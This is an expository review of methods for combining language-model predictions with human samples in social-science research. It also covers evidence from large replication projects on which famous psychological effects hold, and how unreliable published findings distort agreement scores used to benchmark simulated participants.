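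The human result was also uncertain, which makes the models harder to judge. Across the trial's five interventions, the models tuned on the pilot missed the observed effects by 2.3 to 3.0 points on average. A forecast of no effect missed by 2.3 points, and sampling noise alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. Even with more than 8,000 people, the trial was too small to distinguish a model that had learned the effects from one that had learned nothing about them.

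Defenders of simulation can answer that Ludwig and colleagues' conditions are needed only for a guarantee, and that much useful knowledge comes without one. They are right that a model that breaks the conditions may still give the right answer in a given study. But engineers trust a type of bridge that has stood many times before partly because they know which features of a bridge matter. Nobody yet knows which features of a study make a model's errors differ between experimental conditions, so it is hard to say which new studies resemble the old ones closely enough.

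### Correcting a model with a human sample

Calibration measures a model's errors, so researchers don't have to trust its predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method of that name, the best-known version of calibration, for machine-learning predictions of any kind. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to simulated participants, treating people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations".

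Suppose the aim is to estimate the average answer to one question. A sample of n people answers it, and Y is a person's answer. The model predicts an answer f for each of them from their background. The researcher also has the backgrounds of N other people from the same population, perhaps from a census, and the model predicts their answers too. The estimate is the sum of two averages:

estimate = (average of f over the N others) + (average of Y − f over the n people)

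The first average is precise if N is large, but it includes the model's bias. The second estimates that bias with the sign reversed. In expectation, the sum is E(f) + E(Y) − E(f) = E(Y), the true human average. The model's bias cancels however large it is, and the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how the model works.

Because the two groups are separate, their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

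The estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of Var(Y)/n. With a large N, the first term almost vanishes, so the model helps only if its errors vary less than people's answers do. The errors can easily vary more. If the predictions vary as much as the answers and correlate with them at 0.35, the errors have 1.3 times the variance of the answers. Combining the model with a sample of 500 people would then give an estimate only as precise as one from about 385 people without the model.

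Later versions of the method solve this with a weight λ, which sets how much the predictions count:

estimate = (average of Y over the n people) − λ × (average of f over the n people − average of f over the N others)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The variance is smallest when λ = [N/(N + n)] × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting this value gives

variance = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

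where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give the same precision without a model, is therefore n divided by the second bracket.

For 500 people and a correlation of 0.35, ρ² is about 0.12. If N is very large, the effective sample size is 500/(1 − ρ²), or about 570, a gain of 14%. The gain is 12.5% with 5,000 predictions for other people and 6.5% with 500. Beyond a few thousand, more predictions add almost nothing because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

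Suppose 48% of the 500 people would sign a petition. The model's predicted probabilities average 61% for the 500 and 60% for 50,000 others. The model is 13 points too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate. The one-point difference between the averages suggests that the sample happens to include slightly too many willing people. If the predictions vary half as much as the answers, the best weight for this difference is about 0.7, and the estimate moves from 48% to 47.3%. The margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 4.1.

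The gain comes entirely from predicting differences between individuals. If the prompts gave no background on those individuals, every prediction within a condition would be the same, and the two averages of f would be equal. The model would then contribute nothing, even if it had forecast the average effect exactly. Agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to a model's value in calibration.

Egami and colleagues developed a similar estimator, *design-based supervised learning*, which starts from the model's answers and corrects them with a human sample drawn with known probabilities. For a simple average with a random human sample, it is the same as prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1. Ludwig and colleagues instead fit a second model to predict the language model's error for each kind of person, then subtract the predicted error from the language model's answers. This works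 well in large samples if the second model is right.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive estimators of a treatment effect that remain unbiased even in small samples. One of them uses a prediction of each person's answer in both conditions. A person with a high predicted answer in one condition usually has a high one in the other, so the difference between the two varies less than the difference between separate averages would.

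The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) gives an example of a study with a $5,000 budget, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. Using 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others lowers it to 0.043, about the same reduction as nearly doubling the human sample. But the guide's predictions are artificial and were constructed to correlate with the outcomes at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other, far higher than real models have achieved.

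### Gains in practice

In the studies so far, calibration has removed bias well but added little precision. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on one question about diet and two about politics and economics. Simulation alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting the results with 100 human answers reduced the error to 3% to 5%. But the effective sample size rose by only 1% to 7% on average, so the 100 human answers alone would have been almost as precise. When the weight on the model's answers was fixed at 1, adding them cut the effective sample size by 32% to 43%.

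Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied calibration to 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data for the extra backgrounds. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers gave larger gains than language models did. Similarly, Batistoni and colleagues found that in Sweden a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did about as well as the best language model.

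| Study | Human data | Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas | language model | up to 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 100 answers per question | language models, tuned weight | 1% to 14% |
| Wei and Zhu | 83 survey outcomes | conventional models | about 7% to 12% |
| Wei and Zhu | 83 survey outcomes | language models | smaller, but positive |
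| Batistoni and colleagues, Sweden | 1,657 people | language models tuned on a pilot | 6% to 15% |
| Batistoni and colleagues, Sweden | 1,657 people | regression on four questions | 9% to 15% |
| Batistoni and colleagues, Ghana | 45 villages | language models | none distinguishable from zero |

For calibration, predicted probabilities are also more useful than simulated participants' answers. In the Swedish trial, the gain from the models tuned on a pilot averaged 10% when the team used predicted probabilities. It fell to 2% when they replaced each probability with a simulated "yes" or "no", because the random draw added noise.

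Better models may not reduce the need for human data much. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would need to be surveyed to estimate a result as accurately as each model did. The models matched samples of 6 to 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 people on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. If a model's estimate is given the right weight when combined with human data, it adds that many people to the effective sample, so a model that matches 23 people raises a sample of 20 to 43 but a sample of 500 only to 523.

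Combining models does not help much either. All sixteen together were worth only 25 human respondents on the older surveys, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking against people. Adding real answers helped far more. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself and about 50 when its prompt included the results of half the survey's questions.

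The gains are small partly because individual behaviour is hard to predict by any method. Wei and Zhu cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best result explained about 23% of the variation, which would correspond to a 30% gain in effective sample size. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of at least 0.71 between predictions and outcomes. Hullman adds in *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) that answers in psychology are noisy, so no model could predict them very well.

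Ordinary design choices can matter more than the language model. In Batistoni and colleagues' Ghanaian trial, everyone in a village received the same treatment, and the planned human sample came from only 45 villages. Spreading the same number of people across 134 villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%, about as much as recruiting 2.7 times as many people under the original plan.

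Hullman and colleagues also warn that researchers need enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably. By then, they may have enough to answer the question without a model. Calibration makes most sense when each participant is expensive and a small improvement in precision is valuable, as in some health trials.

### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration moves a model's estimate towards what the human sample shows, so it also reproduces the human study's flaws. The corrected estimate will still be biased if a question's wording pushes people towards one answer, or if the two conditions differ in a way the researcher did not intend. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension by Guerdan and colleagues that can adjust for known differences between the sample and the target population, such as when the sample is made up of students, but it does not correct for a badly designed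 experiment.

The same limit applies to chance findings. Suppose the organisation-chart study, whose effect nearly disappeared on replication, had added a model whose predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.35. Its effective sample size would have risen from 64 to about 73. The correction would have removed at most about 12% of the variance due to chance, so it would probably have left a large false effect in place.

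Calibration also doesn't undo selective reporting. If a researcher publishes an outcome because it was significant, a calibrated estimate of it still reflects that selection. Calibration also adds choices, because the researcher must pick a model, a prompt and an estimator. The software guide's worked example runs seven estimators on the same artificial data, in which the true effect is 0.30. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50, and five of the seven are significant. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could report whichever estimate they preferred, so the choice has to be fixed in advance.

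Requiring human data therefore protects against a model's errors but not against errors in human studies, which need other safeguards, such as larger samples and preregistered analysis plans. Hullman and colleagues note that few of the papers they reviewed considered that the human results used as a standard might be biased or noisy.

### The reply from exploratory research

Researchers who use simulation to find ideas can object that this standard is meant for a different purpose. An article from Stanford (2025) lists cheap ways to use models before a main study, including testing assumptions, running pilots and estimating sample sizes. It quotes the researcher Jacy Anthis as saying that research on people "can be time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate". Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, are also concerned with valid inference, but they propose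 guidelines for establishing whether a model succeeds at a particular task.

Hullman and colleagues accept much of this and argue for it themselves. A broad theory may suggest hundreds of possible experiments, of which only a few would show an effect. Pilot studies with people are a poor way to find those few because they are usually too small to give reliable results. Researchers can run every candidate experiment many times on a model at little cost, and false leads will show up when they repeat the experiment with people.

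How much this helps depends on how well the model separates real effects from false ones. When one hypothesis in ten is true, about 31% of the leads from human pilots with 20% power are real effects, although the pilots miss most of the real effects. Yeykelis and colleagues' personas showed a significant effect for 74% of the findings that were significant in people and 58% of those with p values above .1. At those rates, a simulation of 100 such hypotheses would flag seven true ones and 52 false ones. Only 12% of its leads would be real effects, compared with 10% if the hypotheses were chosen at random, though the 58% comes from few findings.

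Small effects are the hardest to screen for. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, in which the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Many effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can reverse their direction in the simulation.

Some researchers suggest using models only to rank candidate interventions, since a ranking can be right even when the model overestimates every effect. Hullman also proposes uses that do not depend on accurate simulation. A researcher could ask a model to generate artificial data with a small effect, or with a few people who respond very strongly, and check whether the planned analysis would work on such data.

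Published records could settle part of the dispute over exploratory use. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations to choose their studies, together with the human results that followed. Over time, this would show how often studies chosen this way succeed with human participants in each field.

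## Which human effects survived large replication projects

Anyone who checks a model against published findings needs to know which ones people really show. Since 2011, large teams of researchers have repeated hundreds of studies to find out. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, count 90 successes among 190 claims (47%) in six such projects. That rate combines effects that appear in almost every sample with effects that disappear when thousands of people take part, so it is a poor predictor of whether a particular finding will replicate.

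### Projects that repeated many studies

Some projects repeat many published studies once each to estimate how reliable a journal or field is. The Many Labs projects test a short list of effects in dozens of places, which gives a precise estimate of each effect's size and how much it varies between places.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Volunteer teams chose articles from small batches, usually repeated the last experiment in each, and asked the original researchers for materials and comments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did, and the average correlation fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Half of the effects from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those from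 social psychology. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than either team's expertise did. Findings with an original p value below .001 replicated 63% of the time (20 of 32), compared with 18% (2 of 11) for those with a p value above .04.

Experiments in economics replicated more often. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 studies from two leading journals, and 11 replicated. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times the original size, and 13 replicated. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated ten prominent experiments on business decisions,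 such as how much stock to order, each at more than one site. Most of the main results held in full or in part.

Most simulated experiments resemble online studies more than laboratory ones. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the journal *PNAS*, all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Fourteen replicated, and the average effect across all 26 fell from d = 0.563 to 0.253. In the successful replications, the new effects were about 70% as large as the originals, so even those originals were somewhat inflated. In the failed replications, the new effects were about 3% as large, so most of those effects seem to have been close to zero.

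*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), known as Many Labs 1, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated clearly and one weakly. The two that failed both tested social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change people's attitudes or behaviour without their noticing. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, 2018) repeated 28 studies in 16 languages across 36 countries and territories, with about half of the 15,305 participants taking each one. Fourteen effects passed a strict threshold of p < .0001, and one more had weak support at p = .03. The median effect fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and nine of the 28 effects were in the opposite direction to the original.

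| Project | Retested | Replicated | Change in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies | 36% | mean r from 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Many Labs 1 | 13 effects | 10 clearly, 1 weakly | some grew, others vanished |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 studies | 61% | to about two thirds of the original |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 studies | 62% | to about half of the original |
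| *Many Labs 2* | 28 effects | 54% | median d from 0.60 to 0.15 |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 studies | 54% | mean d from 0.56 to 0.25 |

### SCORE

The broadest project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. It originally aimed to find out whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate, so it needed a large set of replications to test the predictions against. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The project began with 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It marked 1,500 as eligible, found research teams for 198 and completed replications for 164. Independent reviewers checked each design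 in advance, usually joined by an original author if one was willing.

The teams tested 274 claims from the 164 papers, and 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. When each paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3%. A paper with three of its four claims replicated counts as three quarters of a success, so papers with many claims don't dominate the result. The paper-level rate is the better summary if claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. With the same weighting, 40.4% of the papers produced a null result, and 9.7% produced a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern.

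The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, this is roughly equivalent to a drop from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2. The share of variation that two measures have in common, which is the square of their correlation, fell by 82%, from about 6% to about 1%. The replication found a smaller effect than the original for 80% of papers.

Some of the failed replications probably tested real effects that are much smaller than the original papers claimed, so these figures do not mean that half of the original claims were false. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the one first reported. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, will detect it only about 65% of the time.

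*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) estimates the true size of effects that have been tested in replications. It combines each original result with its replication and corrects for journals' tendency to publish significant results. One of its methods calculates the probability that the true correlation behind each pair is 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Across 211 pairs, the average probability was 28% for a correlation of 0, 32% for 0.1, 26% for 0.3 and 15% for 0.5. By this estimate, roughly a quarter of the effects do not exist and about a third are small. In psychology, more than a third of the pairs were too uncertain to assign to any one size.

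SCORE also examined how much results vary when different analysts use the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever method they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. When researchers score a model on how closely it matches a published effect size, their benchmark therefore depends partly on one team's choice of analysis.

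### The effects that models are most often tested on

Studies of simulated participants repeatedly test the same few famous effects. Most of these effects are far more reliable than the average published finding, although the quality of the evidence varies.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a number on a later estimate. In Many Labs 1, people judged whether a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, was above or below a number that was far too high or far too low, and then gave their own estimate. The effect was larger than the original d = 0.93 on all four questions used. But anchoring is less reliable when the number only appears in passing. In Many Labs 2, naming a phone P97 or P17 was meant to anchor sales forecasts, but it had almost no effect on them. A model that reproduces anchoring may therefore be right or wrong about people, depending on the materials.

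Gain–loss framing comes from a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. The same programme is more popular when it is described as certain to save 200 people than when it is described as certain to let 400 die. Many Labs 1 found an effect about half the original size but still substantial. Framing also affects moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and finds an average effect of d = 0.50, which shrinks after a correction for publication bias. Many Labs 1 also tested the *sunk cost effect*, which is people's reluctance to waste money they have already spent. Participants were slightly more willing to go to a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

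Classic experiments on groups are harder to assess because much of the evidence predates preregistration. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about 37% of the time. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found a large average effect, although it had declined in the United States since the 1950s. *The Power of Social Influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the procedure with 210 people in Switzerland, who conformed 33% of the time.

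*Minimal-group favouritism* is the tendency to favour members of one's own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as people who prefer one painter to another. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) found that people cooperated more with members of their own group (average d = 0.32). The analysis includes real groups as well as arbitrary ones, so it is better evidence for favouritism in general than for the size of the minimal-group effect. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from the ultimatum game. Players offered 40% of the money on average, and the players receiving the offers rejected 16% of them.

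Nobody has repeated Milgram's full obedience experiment on a large scale, because the procedure distressed participants more than is now acceptable. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped the session after the 150-volt shock, when the supposed victim first demands to be let out. Of 40 participants, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that people still obey at that point, but it cannot confirm Milgram's figure of 65% for the whole procedure.

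Social priming and ego depletion, by contrast, largely failed to replicate. Many Labs 1 found that briefly seeing the American flag did not make people more conservative, and that seeing a picture of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. The Experimental Philosophy Blog summarises the later research on moral judgement as showing that "these priming effects do not occur". *Ego depletion* is the idea that using self-control, such as by resisting a temptation or an impulse, makes people do worse on a hard task afterwards. An influential review of earlier studies estimated the effect at d = 0.62. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) found d = 0.04 with 2,141 people, and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) found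 d = 0.06 with 3,531.

*Many Labs 2* is especially useful for testing models because most of its studies consist only of text. One of its strongest results concerns a company chairman who starts a programme for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. People usually call the effect intentional if it is harmful, but not if it is beneficial. Another study, which failed to replicate the original finding, asked people to copy out a story about a good or bad deed and then rate household products. The original participants had wanted cleaning products more after copying the story about the bad deed, as if to wash away guilt.

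In the table below, "robust" means that the effect replicated at about its original size or larger, or that a broad meta-analysis supports it. Effect sizes are in d unless marked otherwise.

| Effect | Main evidence | Original | Replicated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an explicit number | Many Labs 1 | 0.93 | about 1.2 to over 2 | robust |
| Gain–loss framing | Many Labs 1 | 1.13 | about 0.6 | robust but smaller |
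| Discount problem | *Many Labs 2* | odds ratio 4.96 | odds ratio 2.06 | robust but smaller |
| Sunk cost | Many Labs 1 | 0.23 | about 0.3 | robust |
| Asch conformity | Bond and Smith; Franzen and Mader | 37% of answers | 0.92; 33% of answers | robust |
| Minimal-group favouritism | Balliet and colleagues | no comparable figure | 0.32, including real groups | robust |
| Ultimatum offers | Oosterbeek and colleagues | over a third of the money | 40% of the money | robust |
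| Milgram obedience | Burger | 82.5% go past 150 volts | 70% | not tested at scale |
| Social priming (flag; money) | Many Labs 1 | 0.50; 0.80 | 0.03; −0.02 | failed |
| Ego depletion | Vohs and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.06 | failed |
| Harmful side effects seen as intentional | *Many Labs 2* | 1.45 | 1.75 | robust |
| Cheap coat or costly scarf as a gift | *Many Labs 2* | 0.69 | 0.78 | robust |
| False consensus (one version) | *Many Labs 2* | 0.80 | 0.95 | robust |
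| Trolley dilemmas | *Many Labs 2* | 2.50 | 1.35 | robust but smaller |
| Number in a phone's name | *Many Labs 2* | 0.30 | 0.04 | failed |
| Line length on an organisation chart | *Many Labs 2* | 0.55 | 0.03 | failed |
| Guilt and cleaning products | *Many Labs 2* | 1.02 | about 0 | failed |

The verdict on the discount problem applies to updated prices, since Li and Feldman's replication with the original $5 saving failed.

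In most of the robust cases, the manipulation changes something people are directly thinking about, such as the number they have to compare or the harm they have to judge. The failures mostly involve an incidental cue that is supposed to influence people without their thinking about it. This pattern comes from a short list and may not hold generally. Famous judgement problems mostly test real effects, so a researcher who tests a model only on them learns little about whether it also produces effects that people do not show.

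### Disputes over what a failure means

Replications always differ from the original study in some way, so defenders of a finding can argue that the difference caused a failed replication. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in their *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, cite, for example, a study that asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication, which asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also found that about 60% of studies replicated when the original researchers had endorsed the new design in advance, compared with about 15% when they had not.

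That gap might show that poor designs caused many of the failures. But researchers may also be more willing to endorse a replication when they are confident in the finding, in which case the endorsement would predict success without causing it. To separate the two explanations, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) took ten of the Open Science Collaboration's replications whose designs the original researchers had criticised. In *Many Labs 5*, they revised the designs with expert reviewers and ran both versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Better designs therefore helped very little, at least for these ten findings.

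Copying the original materials exactly is not always the most faithful choice. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or leaders in general, and the original paper may not make this clear. Researchers face the same decision when they give an old study to a model, since the model may simulate people from a different year than those in the human data.

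Changes in society could also undo an effect. Some of the original researchers in Holzmeister and colleagues' project worried that the COVID-19 pandemic had altered how people would respond. The team asked 162 social scientists to judge, for each study, whether the pandemic had made replication more or less likely. Their answers had almost no relation to the replication results (a correlation of 0.01). The experts therefore could not identify which studies the pandemic had affected, though it may still have influenced some of them.

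Effects that were small on average were rarely strong in some countries and absent in others, so differences between populations are probably not the main reason for failed replications. The Many Labs projects were designed to look for such differences. *Many Labs 1* concluded that replicability depends more "on the effect itself than on the sample and setting". In *Many Labs 2*, 11 of the 28 effects varied between sites by more than chance would explain, but these were mostly the largest effects. Only one effect with an average near zero varied in this way. Results also differed little between laboratory and online samples, or between Western, industrialised countries and others.

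Differences between samples can still change the size of a real effect. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) tested effects that underlie many attempts to change behaviour on more than 11,000 people from one in-person and ten online panels. Effect sizes depended on how attentive, experienced and knowledgeable the participants were, and on how well they reasoned. Typical personas specify age, gender and politics but none of these characteristics. A simulated sample could therefore match a human sample on every trait in the prompt but differ in traits that change the size of the effect.

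Researchers who accept a replication's design may still disagree about whether it succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for success to the SCORE data and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. To show why the criteria give different results, the last column of the table applies six of them to a hypothetical paper with the project's median values. The original study had 206 participants and found r = 0.25, while the replication had 545 and found r = 0.10.

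| Criterion | Counts as a success if | SCORE rate | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two results combined are significant | 74.8% | success |
| Small telescopes | the new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have detected | 69.3% | success |
| Prediction interval | sampling error in both studies could explain the difference | 51.2% | success, narrowly |
| Statistical significance | the new effect is significant and in the original direction | 49.3% | success |
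| Original interval | the new effect lies within the original study's 95% interval | 38.6% | failure |
| Replication interval | the original effect lies within the replication's 95% interval | 28.6% | failure |

The replication's interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. It excludes zero, which is evidence of an effect, but it also excludes 0.25, so the effect is smaller than the original study reported. Statistical significance is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model should show the effect at all. A researcher scoring the size of the model's effect also needs to know that the published figure was too high.

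Some criteria for judging replication are also unreliable. A simple meta-analysis treats the original result as unbiased, even though journals mostly publish significant results. Van Aert and colleagues calculated that, in the worst condition they examined, this method would give a significant result 73% of the time when there was no effect. They found that most of the other criteria were also untrustworthy when the true effect was small or zero, unless both studies were very large. They recommend estimating the effect from both studies, with a correction for bias, rather than deciding yes or no on whether it replicated.

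Two criteria can also give similar overall replication rates while disagreeing about individual studies. In Holzmeister and colleagues' project, 14 of the 26 experiments replicated by statistical significance and 15 by the prediction interval, but four replicated only by significance and five only by the prediction interval. If researchers sort findings into true and false before testing a model on them, a reasonable change of criterion could therefore move about a third of the findings to the other list.

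The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between fields. According to *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, success rates ranged from 36% to 68% in the large psychology project and from 61% to 78% in the economics one, depending on the method. Economics looks far more reliable than psychology if one compares 61% with 36%, but comparing rates from different methods could make psychology look more reliable.

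### Why SCORE's rate does not apply to every set of studies

SCORE's rate describes one group of papers, and a set of findings chosen to test language models may differ from that group in several ways. The rate therefore doesn't imply that about half of the findings in any given benchmark are wrong.

The replication rate depends most on how researchers choose the findings. Holzmeister and colleagues asked social scientists to bet on which of 41 experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 that traders considered most likely to succeed, the 12 they considered least likely, and two chosen at random. The success rate was 83% in the top group and 33% in the bottom group. These experiments came from the same journal, the same four years and the same website, so an informed choice among similar studies was enough to change the rate by 50 percentage points. In SCORE, experts predicted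 the outcome correctly about three quarters of the time. A benchmark's replication rate will probably be well above one half if researchers fill it with effects that their colleagues trust, and below one half if they look for surprising findings.

Only 98 of SCORE's 164 papers were replicated with new data. For the other 66, the teams tested the claim on existing data that the original study had not used, such as a different survey or official records. Many of those claims concern firms, schools or countries, so they can't be tested on simulated participants. The two groups had similar success rates (48% and 51%), but the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in studies with new data and only from 0.13 to 0.10 in the others. The fall from 0.28 to 0.11 is therefore a better guide to how inflated the effects in a set of experiments are likely to be than the overall fall from 0.25 to 0.10,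 which mixes the two groups.

SCORE's results for separate fields are too imprecise to help much. Education had the highest replication rate (63%, from 13 papers) and economics the lowest (42.5%, from 24), but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .76). The closest available comparison for Yeykelis and colleagues' marketing experiments is the rate for business, which includes marketing. That rate was 47%, but with 36 papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. The rate for the marketing experiments may be higher, since many of their findings had very low p values.

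SCORE's sample was not fully random either. The researchers drew the original papers at random, but a replication went ahead only if a team with the right skills and enough money wanted to do it. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of those with a completed replication. Studies that were expensive or needed unusual participants were more likely to drop out, and nobody knows whether those are more or less reliable than the rest. The papers date from 2009 to 2018. Since then, more journals have required researchers to share their data and code, and preregistration has become more common. The Center for Open Science suggests that newer papers might hold up better, though SCORE cannot test this.

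Finally, SCORE included only claims of a positive result. Many tests of language models, including the one by Yeykelis and colleagues, also score models on null results. A replication rate for positive claims can't show how many of those null results are correct. Some come from studies too small to detect a real effect, and a model that correctly produces the effect would be scored as wrong.

Checking each finding separately is therefore safer than applying an average. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is a searchable database that pairs more than 4,700 findings with attempts to replicate or reproduce them, and quotes the passage supporting each recorded outcome. FORRT warns that the database is incomplete and that an entry is not a verdict on a paper. Many published findings have no replication attempts, and for those a researcher can only estimate the chance that the effect is real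 from the strength of the original evidence and the record of similar studies.

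## How unreliable human results distort a model's score

If people do not show a published effect, a model that behaves exactly as they do will fail to reproduce it, and a benchmark that includes the effect will count this as an error. The size of the distortion depends on how many of the findings are false and on whether the score uses significance, effect sizes or correlations.

### Agreement with papers and agreement with people

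Suppose a benchmark consists of published positive findings, all of which researchers have since tried to replicate. Let q be the share that replicated. The model's *hit rate*, s, is the share of those findings that it also reproduces. Its *false reproduction rate*, f, is the share of the failed findings that it reproduces all the same. The agreement rate A, which compares the model with the original papers, is then

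A = qs + (1 − q)f

Both terms are positive, so reproducing a failed finding raises the score as much as reproducing a real one. The table applies the formula to two invented models and 100 findings, of which 50 replicated. The selective model has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false reproduction rate of 0.1. The indiscriminate model has a rate of 0.8 for both.

| | Selective model | Indiscriminate model |
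|---|---|---|
| Reproduces, of the 50 that replicated | 45 | 40 |
| Reproduces, of the 50 that failed | 5 | 40 |
| Agrees with the original papers | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agrees with the replications | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The indiscriminate model agrees with the papers much more often than the selective model, but its results carry no information about people, because 40 of the 80 effects it shows are real, the same proportion as in the whole benchmark. Of the 50 effects the selective model shows, 45 are real.

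A perfect simulator, with s = 1 and f = 0, would have an agreement rate of q, which is 50% here. That is the same as the selective model's rate and 30 points below the indiscriminate model's. The selective model has a higher agreement rate than the indiscriminate one only if more than 87.5% of the findings replicate, and few collections of findings are that reliable. Even the 12 online experiments that traders trusted most in Holzmeister and colleagues' project had a replication rate of 83%.

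### What an agreement rate of 76% implies

Researchers who test a model on published findings usually know A but not s or f. They can still work out the lowest false reproduction rate that fits the score. Rearranging the formula gives f = (A − qs)/(1 − q). Since s cannot exceed 1,

f ≥ (A − q)/(1 − q)

Yeykelis and colleagues reported 76% agreement on main effects. If half of the findings would replicate, the model must have reproduced at least (0.76 − 0.5)/0.5, or 52%, of those that would not. If 70% would replicate, the minimum is (0.76 − 0.7)/0.3, or 20%. If 76% or more would replicate, the minimum is zero.

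These minimums assume that the model reproduces every real effect. With a more ordinary hit rate of 85%, the false reproduction rate would be 67% at q = 0.5 and 55% at q = 0.7. An agreement rate of 76% is also consistent, for any q, with a hit rate and a false reproduction rate that are both 76%. The model would then not distinguish real effects from false ones.

The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of q, which nobody has measured for these marketing findings. Setting q to the lowest success rate in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 28.6%, gives a minimum of 66%, while the highest rate, 74.8%, gives a minimum of 5%.

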